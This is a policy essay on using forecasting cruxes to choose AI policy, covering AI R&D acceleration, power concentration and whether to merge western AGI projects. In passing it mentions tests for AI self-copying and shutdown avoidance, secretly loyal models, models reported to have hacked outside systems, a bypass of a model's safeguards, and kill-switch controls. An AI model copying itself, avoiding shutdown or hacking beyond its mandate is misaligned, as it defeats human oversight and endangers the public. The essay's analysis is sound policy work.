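Resolving one of the best cruxes in the 2023 project was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. Whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, was among the strongest cruxes. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would make them more worried, and the concerned group would worry less if years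 passed without one. Progress on many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, though people discuss them far more.

Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the probability of some severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. So it isn't surprising that few answers available by 2030 would bring the two groups together.

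A question can also have a high value of discrimination when its answer would change no decision. The two people in the earlier example put the chance of power concentration at 5% and 40%, but both want audits of AI models. Suppose that each would say 45% if a certain event happened and 4% if it didn't, and they disagree only about how likely the event is. Learning whether it happened would bring them to the same figure, so the question scores 100%. But the answer would change neither person's vote unless audits stop being worth their cost somewhere between 5% and 4%.

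The opposite failure is worse for policy. The pair who both said 15% but disagreed about the merger have no disagreement to remove on this measure, so every possible question scores zero or less, even one that would settle their argument. A study that recruits people because their headline probabilities differ would have left them out.

An informative crux may not help with a decision. For both groups in the collaboration, for example, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. A forecaster can reasonably update on that, since thoughtful colleagues usually have reasons for changing their minds, but a legislator choosing which law to pass would need to know what those reasons were.

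### From a forecast of the outcome to a forecast for each policy

McCaslin and colleagues say researchers should choose an outcome that bears strongly on current policy, but they don't present their own list as policy advice. They describe finding good questions as the start of a cycle. Forecasters would next make "risk mitigation forecasts", predicting which policies would reduce the risk most and at what cost. Policymakers would then say whether the forecasts were useful and how to make them more useful, and their answers would shape the next questions.

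This is a fair reply to the complaint that the rankings don't recommend a policy. But McCaslin and colleagues also argue that events on the way to a policy-relevant outcome must themselves be relevant to policy, in proportion to how strongly they are tied to the outcome and how likely we are to observe them. That doesn't follow, as the legislators' crux A (the speed of AI progress) showed. Researchers who first discard the questions that don't move the headline probability, and only then ask about policies, may also lose a question whose answer would reverse the choice, such as crux B (whether checks on a single project would hold).

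The interviews also allowed any connection between a warning sign and extinction, causal or not, so a high score doesn't mean that preventing the sign would help. An AI arms race might be a sign of danger because it makes developers careless, or because governments only start one when they believe AI is about to become very powerful. Ending the race would help much more in the first case.

A survey that asked for forecasts under each policy wouldn't need to be much longer. A forecaster now gives one starting forecast and, for each of thirteen questions, the probability of a yes and the probability of the outcome after a yes, for a total of 27 numbers. To compare two policies, she would give a starting forecast for each policy and, for each question, the probability of a yes and the probability of the outcome after a yes under each policy. That makes 41 numbers, assuming the choice of policy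 doesn't affect how likely a yes is. If a policy might lower the risk of AI takeover but raise the risk of power concentration, or the reverse, as a merger might, she would have to do this for both outcomes.

It is harder to say whether the numbers would be reliable. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give conditional probabilities consistent with their other answers. Between two of the surveys, one superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 1% to 4.2%, and another's rose from 0.1% to 0.4%. There is also no obvious group to defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

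Even with more practice, forecasters who make a separate forecast for each policy will see events test at most one of them. If a legislature created a centralized project, nobody would find out whether a forecaster who correctly predicted the results was badly wrong about what would have happened without it.

### Has any of this changed a decision?

In 2026, some people who had been enthusiastic about forecasting began to say publicly that it hadn't proved worthwhile. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written by someone who had spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, compares it to cryptocurrency, a tool whose admirers look for problems to solve with it. The author estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that nobody can point to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better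 decision about something important, whereas animal campaigners can point to hens that are no longer in cages. Others who had worked with officials complained that forecasters give precise answers to questions no decision-maker has asked, when officials often want help working out which questions to ask.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that he couldn't make most of the details public. One example he gave concerned cruxes. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and progress on those benchmarks turned out not to be a crux for disagreements about AI's impact. The institute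 heard that this had contributed to a decision by Coefficient Giving, a large funder, to invite proposals for better benchmarks.

If that account is right, an answer about what was *not* a crux helped to change where a funder put its money. The success is modest because the funder was choosing what to measure, which doesn't show that the new benchmarks changed anyone's policy towards AI. One commenter objected that showing a forecast informed a decision isn't enough, since the forecast could have made the decision worse. Another, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research, proposed looking at what share of an organization's spending is informed by forecasts and how far the forecasts shift it. That would at least measure changes in what people do, though not whether the changes were improvements.

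The two sides disagree less about what helps decision-makers than their argument suggests. The chief executive wrote that conditional policy forecasts, such as how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, often help decision-makers most. He also wrote that fitting these forecasts to decision-makers' needs remains one of the field's big challenges. He expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, which would make it easy to collect the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find cruxes. Cheap forecasts would remove the cost of asking 41 questions instead of 27, but someone would still have to find out which policies the legislators were considering.

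### What foreign policy experts expect

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, dealt more directly with concentrated power. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 362 people responded between 30 April and 16 June 2026. They estimated, on a scale from two or three to dozens, how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these experts, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion, and only 10% chose a point near the middle.

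The likely reason for the split is itself a crux. Brandt and Segal explain in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that one group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, so that only a few can afford it, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced models smaller and cheaper. Knowing which group is right would clearly change a forecast of how many actors there will be. It might also change a decision, since a national project could have trouble keeping a lead that dozens of others could cheaply match.

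The 46% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and another sample might have split differently. The council recruited from its own members and those of an affiliated network. Of those who gave details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. Only 32% of that oldest group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Most respondents knew much more about international relations than about AI, and 39% described themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with its technical developments.

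Brandt and Segal asked respondents what would concentrate AI capabilities and what would spread them. More than 60% thought that nationalizing a leading AI laboratory would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread them. About 43% expected a binding international treaty to concentrate them, perhaps because they had nuclear arms control in mind. These answers are more useful for policy than the rankings of cruxes about extinction because they concern things that governments and companies could choose to do.

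These forecasts still aren't enough to decide whether to take the actions. Brandt and Segal asked about the direction of each effect and about how many actors could build advanced AI. Power might be well checked with only two or three developers if courts and legislatures are effective. Dozens of governments might each use their own AI to make their rulers impossible to remove. Nationalization might put fewer people in charge of the technology but also give a legislature its first real say over it. A supporter and an opponent of merging the leading companies could both agree with the 60%, because they disagree about whether anyone could restrain the people running the merged project.

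## Do timelines and the speed of AI progress change the choice?

In the legislators' example, knowing the speed of AI progress (crux A) had no value because we assumed that fast progress raised the risk under both policies by the same proportion. If speed also made some policies more useful and others useless, the legislators would have a reason to find out how fast progress will be. The same is true of when AI will match human experts and how much human labour it will replace, which also strongly affect people's estimates of the risk.

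### When AI matches human experts

Informed people disagree by decades about AI timelines, and the same people give dates decades apart when asked different questions. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. Asked about every human occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks. At the early end, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that some experts expect AI to take over all AI research within a few years.

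Earlier arrival of AI raises the overall probability of power concentration partly because the forecast then covers more time with AI. A forecast to 2100 includes seventy years of risk if AI arrives in 2030, but only ten if it arrives in 2090. More importantly, courts, legislatures and auditors would have less time to prepare.

For someone choosing a policy, the date mostly affects which projects can be finished in time. Let $T$ be the time until the dangerous capability arrives, $d$ the time a project takes, and $b$ the reduction in risk if the project is ready. The expected benefit is then

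$$P(T>d)\times b.$$

80,000 Hours suggests both protecting whistleblowers and building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries can run advanced AI. Suppose a legislature has the money and attention for only one of these. The whistleblower law takes a year and lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and the data centres take five years and lower it by 4. If the legislators are 90% sure that at least a year remains, they should choose the data centres when the chance of having more than five years is above 22.5%. Two legislators who put that chance at 30% and 80% disagree a great deal about timelines but should vote the same way. A third who puts it at 15% should vote for the whistleblower law. (The sum treats half-finished data centres as worthless, which is probably too harsh.)

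### How a small lead could become decisive

Only a few thousand people do research on the most advanced AI. GovAI argues that if AI could do their work, a company could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and that these would help build better AI. This could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that faster AI progress can shift the distribution of power by widening the gap in capability between companies. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If a follower takes the same path as the leader, the gap is roughly the leader's head start multiplied by the current rate of progress. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month head start would be worth two and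 a half years of progress at the usual rate.

The philosopher William MacAskill takes the argument further in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note he describes as work in progress. He assumes that alignment is achievable, so the first project to build AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) must decide whom its AI will ultimately obey. The most obvious answer is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion soon turns AGI into superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. MacAskill suggests that the project might automate almost the entire economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force the project to give power back, though it could choose to, for instance by publishing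 its models.

MacAskill thinks that whether the first project decides what follows depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the explosion. Speed determines how much progress the project makes during its head start. Scale means how long the rapid progress lasts, and therefore how capable the AI eventually becomes. An explosion is concentrated if the project can carry it through without relying on outsiders. A fast explosion that soon ended would let rivals catch up, and one that needed a steady supply of foreign chips would give the chipmakers some influence over what follows.

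Some people doubt that there will be an explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split between observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who consider AI research tools a mundane extension of existing software. MacAskill himself describes a possible future in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

Others accept the explosion but doubt that a company could exploit it, because a government can monitor a company, has far more force and can take the company over. Nonplus puts all the routes involving an AI company leader at only about 8%, mainly for this reason. But a government that seizes the leading company also acquires its lead, and most of the risk in nonplus's forecast involves a head of government. The objection is therefore stronger evidence against a chief executive taking power than against anyone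 taking power.

MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that foreign governments could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, unless they received a copy of the model. But like a domestic takeover, this requires officials to notice what is happening and act before the lead is too large, so it works less well when progress is faster.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on self-acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

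According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and it guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it.

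Readers can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He also reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

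If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old rate. That would help a company commercially, but it wouldn't let it overpower a government. The assessment also covers only Anthropic. If its rivals have sped up as much, it is no more months ahead of them than before.

The trend is more worrying than the present level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though Cotra calls this the naive extrapolation. But METR also found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's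 researchers described "signs of life". These findings should raise most people's estimates of the chance that somebody will gain a decisive lead, but whether they should also change anyone's vote depends on the policy.

### Policies for fast and slow progress

Audits and transparency rules are a good idea whether AI progress is fast or slow. GovAI recommends putting auditors inside the leading companies and requiring the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and whether AI has a part in important research decisions. If progress is fast, the auditors may be the only outsiders who know these things. They would still be useful if it is slow, because they can look for secret loyalties at modest cost.

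Speed does affect how the audits should work. Anthropic was progressing at twice the old rate during METR's eleven-week visit, so it made progress that would previously have taken about five months. At ten times the old rate, it would have made more than two years' worth, and a report on what the auditors saw in the first week would be out of date by the time they published it. That is a reason to have auditors permanently on site.

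METR's work also shows that an outsider can add to a company's own risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports, and partway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A law could give auditors rights regardless of the company's goodwill, and the case for such a law doesn't depend on whether the acceleration is 1.3 or 3.

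Rules that limit a leader's advantage may matter more when one developer is pulling far ahead than when progress is slow. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. If progress is slow, competition already gives outsiders much of this access, since a company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to rivals with one nearly as good. If one developer is pulling far ahead, it may gain more by keeping its model to itself than by selling access, and the rule would stop it from withholding the model.

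Suppose such a rule lowers the total risk by 4 percentage points if one developer would otherwise get a decisive lead. If nobody would, it raises the risk by half a point, because more people get dangerous capabilities for little benefit. The rule then breaks even when the chance of a decisive lead is about 11%. A legislator whom METR's findings moved from 5% to 15% should switch to supporting the rule. One who went from 40% to 60% made a larger revision but should support the rule at either estimate. For a legislator at 50%, learning before the vote whether a developer would get a decisive lead would reduce the expected risk by only another quarter of a point.

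Legislators could also make the leader sell the weights of its older models, so that buyers could run them without its permission. This too would help most against a runaway leader. But when progress is ten times faster than usual, a year-old model is as outdated as a ten-year-old model would normally be. A rule that set the age in months would therefore give buyers the least useful models when they most needed good ones. A limit on the capability gap between the leader's best model and the ones it sells would be better, though someone would have to measure that gap.

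GovAI lists a speed limit on the growth of capabilities among the options. The limit would bind nobody if progress turned out to be slow, so legislators have reason to prepare one even if they aren't sure capabilities will explode. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower gains. Getting rival companies and countries to obey a limit is the harder problem. GovAI wants governments to develop ways to verify international agreements before they are needed, which is sensible even if timelines are long but becomes urgent if they are short.

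### Fast laboratories in a slow world

If AI progress inside Anthropic becomes twice as fast, hospitals and armies won't necessarily change twice as fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI might find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years.

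They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and this result may not last given the pace of improvement. It is compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks and leaves open how well the gains carry over to messier work.

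If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, a leading developer would have trouble automating an economy or equipping an army before others responded. That would weaken the case for forced access and leave time for slower projects such as building data centres and reforming institutions. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

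But slow adoption could also help a developer that wanted power. An AI company can use a new model the day it is ready, while a court or a ministry may take years to adopt the previous one, so the gap between them could grow even if the economy hardly changed. Slow organizations would protect everyone else if a power grab required factories and soldiers, but they might not if hacking and persuasion were enough. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such surprises and want to measure progress towards self-improving AI to get early warnings, so they have a reason to want better information about the laboratories.

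### How far AI replaces human labour

Power could become concentrated even if no developer gets a decisive lead, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could reinforce itself, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

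Large undertakings have also required the cooperation of many people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A small group with an AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade so many people that its plans were acceptable, and a strike would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work. Extensive automation therefore raises the headline probability even if ten companies have equally good AI.

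For the same reason, rules aimed at a single leader wouldn't solve the problem. Access to an excellent model might help someone start a business, but it wouldn't restore her bargaining power if employers had the same model and far more computers to run it on. Extensive automation strengthens the case for taxing AI's profits, spreading its ownership and protecting political rights that people no longer have the economic power to defend. If AI mostly helps people do their existing jobs, ordinary tax and welfare policy may be enough. The extent of automation can therefore change a legislator's choice even if she is certain there will be no intelligence explosion.

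The risk of someone seizing power may depend more on which jobs AI takes than on how many. A country that automated half its office work but kept human soldiers would be harder to seize than one that automated its army but kept its office workers, even if the second had lost fewer jobs. The legislature can influence this directly by deciding which posts in the army and civil service must be held by humans. Requiring AI systems to obey the law would be worthwhile in either country.

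Redistribution may have to come before the need for it is obvious, while voters still have the economic power to demand it. Legislators who are unsure whether it will be needed could pass a tax now, to take effect only if labour's share of national income falls below a set level.

The last column below leaves out audits, transparency rules and a requirement that AI systems obey the law, because all three are worth having whatever the answers are.

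| Question | Effect on the headline probability | Actions the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match human experts? | Earlier arrival raises it, since institutions have less time to prepare | Whether to start projects that take years, such as data centres in more democracies |
| Will self-accelerating research give one developer a decisive lead? | A yes raises it a great deal | Required access to leading models and the sale of older models' weights |
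| Will human organizations set the pace of AI's effects? | A yes probably lowers it, unless hacking and persuasion are enough to seize power | How urgent limits on a leader are, compared with resilience and institutional reform |
| How far will AI replace human labour? | Extensive replacement raises it, even with many equal developers | New taxes on AI profits, wider ownership of AI and which public posts must stay human |

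## What would reverse the advice on one AI project or many?

The legislators in the invented example preferred many developers to a single project by five percentage points, and one answer about the checks on that project could reverse their choice. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, updated in March 2025, examines the real arguments about centralizing AGI development. They define centralizing as merging all the western projects to build AGI, or shutting down all but the leader, and they use "western" to mean mostly American. They think it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad.

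### Four effects of a merger

A single project would have no Western rival, so its staff could spend more time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect some benefit from this, though perhaps a small one. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulators could slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reasons to expose faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

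Merging the American AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the country's computing power might speed up American progress, and a longer lead could let the United States pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most useful. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to obstruct the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

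It is also uncertain whether one project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend than several companies, though it could have more staff and buildings to protect if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced. It could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson expect its model weights to be harder to steal, but they also expect thieves to try harder to get them.

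A single AI project would make power more concentrated, though it's unclear by how much. Without rival developers, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct such as training a secret loyalty into a model. The project would have less need to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have to use weaker systems. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be, partly because the president's attention wouldn't be divided among them.

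It is therefore fairly clear that a merger would reduce racing at home and concentrate power more, but its effects on the race with China and on security are unclear. Hadshar and Davidson argue against centralizing because they doubt the benefits would be large. They think regulation could restrain the western race, the government could secure several companies, and a merger would lead China to speed up. If any of these is wrong, the case for a merger is stronger.

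### What a monopoly could buy

William MacAskill, by contrast, tentatively supports a temporary monopoly run by a coalition of democracies in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, mainly because it would give the project more time. Being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable, since AI systems could by then do much of the safety research. A developer without competitors could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI and would find it easier to protect its weights.

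This argument depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow, nobody needs a monopoly to get a few extra months. MacAskill has become more hesitant about his proposal because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson argue that they overlook the number of projects. Every project that builds AGI is another chance to build a misaligned system, and a single failure might be a catastrophe. If four projects each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 19%. Companies that train their models in similar ways would tend to succeed or fail together, so 19% is too high for them. But unless the projects would always fail together, four are riskier than one of the same quality.

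Other advocates care more about public control than about gaining time. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own while people's jobs and freedom are at stake. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Neither proposal requires a merger. A government could own two laboratories and let them compete. The race might then continue, even though the laboratories would no longer be independent of the state. Opponents object to public control itself. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution has brought similar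 calls for it.

### Can several companies keep their models from thieves?

If several companies have leading models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose there are four, each with an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 34%, so a single project would be safer unless the harder attacks on it raised its risk above 34%. Now suppose the government imposes strict security rules that reduce each company's risk to 3%. The combined risk falls to about 11%, so a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. A merger therefore helps most if good security is possible for one project but not for several.

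Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, but they acknowledge they aren't security experts. Critics reply that the industry would be only as secure as its weakest member, and that more people would know enough to leak something important.

One critic argues that a merged project and separate companies should be compared when their AI is equally capable, rather than on the same date, because the danger depends much more on what the AI can do than on the date. If pooled computing power speeds up the merged project, its AI would be more capable than the companies' AI on any given date, and so more worth stealing. But if the project would reach in 2030 what the companies would reach in 2032, it should be compared in 2030 with the companies in 2032. Thieves would then want both about equally, which weakens the objection that one project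 would be a more tempting target. However, the merged project would have had two years less to build its defences, and courts and legislatures would have had two years less to prepare. If merging slowed progress, the project would have more time than the companies to prepare.

History offers little guidance on whether a merger would speed up progress or slow it down. The Manhattan Project, the usual example of speed, didn't merge existing competitors, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it. Some people blame slow progress in fusion research on governments that concentrated their funding on one kind of reactor, while others think fusion was too hard for the materials of the time. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in entirely the wrong direction.

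The legislators could learn a lot about security before voting. The government could have skilled hackers try to steal model weights from every leading company, tighten the security rules, and repeat the test. Washington already does some classified work with several companies. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of June 2026 invites them to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. The scheme is voluntary and concerns what the models can do, so it doesn't show that the companies could keep out a determined foreign state. Even if the hackers succeeded, that might not justify a merger if the stolen models would do little harm. The harm depends on whether wide access to the models favours attackers or defenders.

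### Can regulation slow the race at home?

The clearest benefit of a merger is less racing between domestic companies, and that benefit is larger if rules can't stop separate companies from cutting corners. The evidence from 2026 on whether rules can do so is discouraging. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary commitment of 29 September, which mentions future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the problem as solved. The same day, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

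However, Washington can hold back a leading company. The Cairo Review describes how officials temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a model the company had judged ready for release, because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision. The episode doesn't show that the government would intervene predictably or for good reasons.

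Legislators could pass binding rules, see whether the companies behaved differently, and still merge the companies' projects later. Separating a merged project would be much harder. If the rules failed, legislators would need to know why. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a good single project and a good set of regulated companies both depend on a competent government. A merger might solve the problem if the rules failed because companies hid information from officials, but if they failed because the officials didn't care about safety, a merger would put the same officials in charge of the only project. One critic stopped weighing the advantages of an American project because they expected the Trump administration to appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers.

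### Would China keep up?

Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would prompt China to speed up, leaving the American lead no larger. They acknowledge that they would be wrong if China lacked the computing power to compete. More recent evidence makes such a shortage look likely, at least for the next few years.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger*, also from Epoch AI, puts the Horinger site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that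 the chips Huawei produces will provide roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's, and they don't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge expansion of electricity generation could help it narrow the gap. But more electricity can't replace missing chips, and China has found other ways to get access to them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that Chinese access to foreign cloud services is equivalent to about 1 million H100s this year, twelve times the capacity at Horinger, and could reach 2.8 million by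 the end of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China's ability to keep up therefore depends partly on American decisions about exports and rentals. Legislators who wanted a merger to lengthen the American lead would have to restrict both.

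China's intentions are harder to measure. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider tighter control of its AI companies if it saw evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold. Chinese analysts already take Anthropic's work with the US National Security Agency as a sign that Washington is absorbing its AI companies, and they would probably read a merger the same way. But forcing China's companies together might slow them down, because they rely on competition and on talented young researchers who might leave. The shortage of chips therefore weakens the objection that China would speed up, but it strengthens the objection about theft, because a China that couldn't win by building its own models would have more reason to steal American ones or sabotage the project.

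A longer lead reduces the danger only if the United States uses it to slow down. A merged project could decide on its own to slow down. Separate companies would need a rule that bound them all, because any company that paused by itself would be overtaken by another. If the government could enforce such a rule, the lead the United States already has might be long enough without a merger.

Analysts can count data centres and chips before anyone votes on a merger, but they can't observe China's reaction until the US announces the merger. China's response to smaller steps would provide some evidence of how it would react.

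### Would the checks on a single project hold?

Hadshar and Davidson are most sceptical about this question, the legislators' crux B. A government could require a single project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. It could also publish the project's risk assessments, limit its ties to the executive, and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so only because a policy required it, and someone could change the policy. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that comes close to explaining convincingly what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

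How confident the legislators need to be that the checks would hold depends on the other cruxes. In the invented example, the two policies were equally good when the chance of this was 71%. The next table shows that break-even point for different risks of AI takeover, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| What the legislators believe | Takeover risk, many developers | Takeover risk, one project | Break-even confidence in the checks |
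|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 15% | 71% |
| Regulation restrains most of the western race | 16% | 15% | 88% |
| Regulation fails and the race gets worse | 25% | 15% | 50% |
| China speeds up and cancels the benefit of merging | 20% | 20% | 92% |
| The US gets a longer lead and uses it to slow down | 20% | 10% | 50% |

Good news about China or bad news about regulation can therefore lower the confidence required a good deal. But even in the rows that most favour a merger, somebody who thought the checks more likely to fail than to hold should still prefer many developers. (Different views about how bad a takeover would be compared with a human tyranny would move all these figures.)

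Independent companies can refuse government requests, as a recent dispute shows. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work but refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If there were only a single government project, nobody outside it could refuse such uses. This protection may be weak, though, because a ministry that one company turns away can approach another.

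MacAskill tries to design checks that would work without the project's cooperation. His model is Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban large training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its loyalties, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners.

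Votes alone wouldn't restrain an American president who controlled the computers, so half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in all of them. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries. MacAskill thinks it plausible that the US government would reject the kill switches. Alternatively, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

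This is a more concrete answer to Hadshar and Davidson's question than a promise to respect the law. But the partners would have to notice an abuse and act before the project's AI could help somebody disable the switches or rebuild the missing capacity at home. Their control over chipmaking gives them influence while the United States needs their factories, but advanced AI might end that need. MacAskill himself lists the concentration of power among his main worries about the plan when comparing it with well-regulated private development.

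Hadshar and Davidson suggest another design, in which the single project would handle only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. There would then be no western race to train ever larger models, and the project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or spend the profits on political influence.

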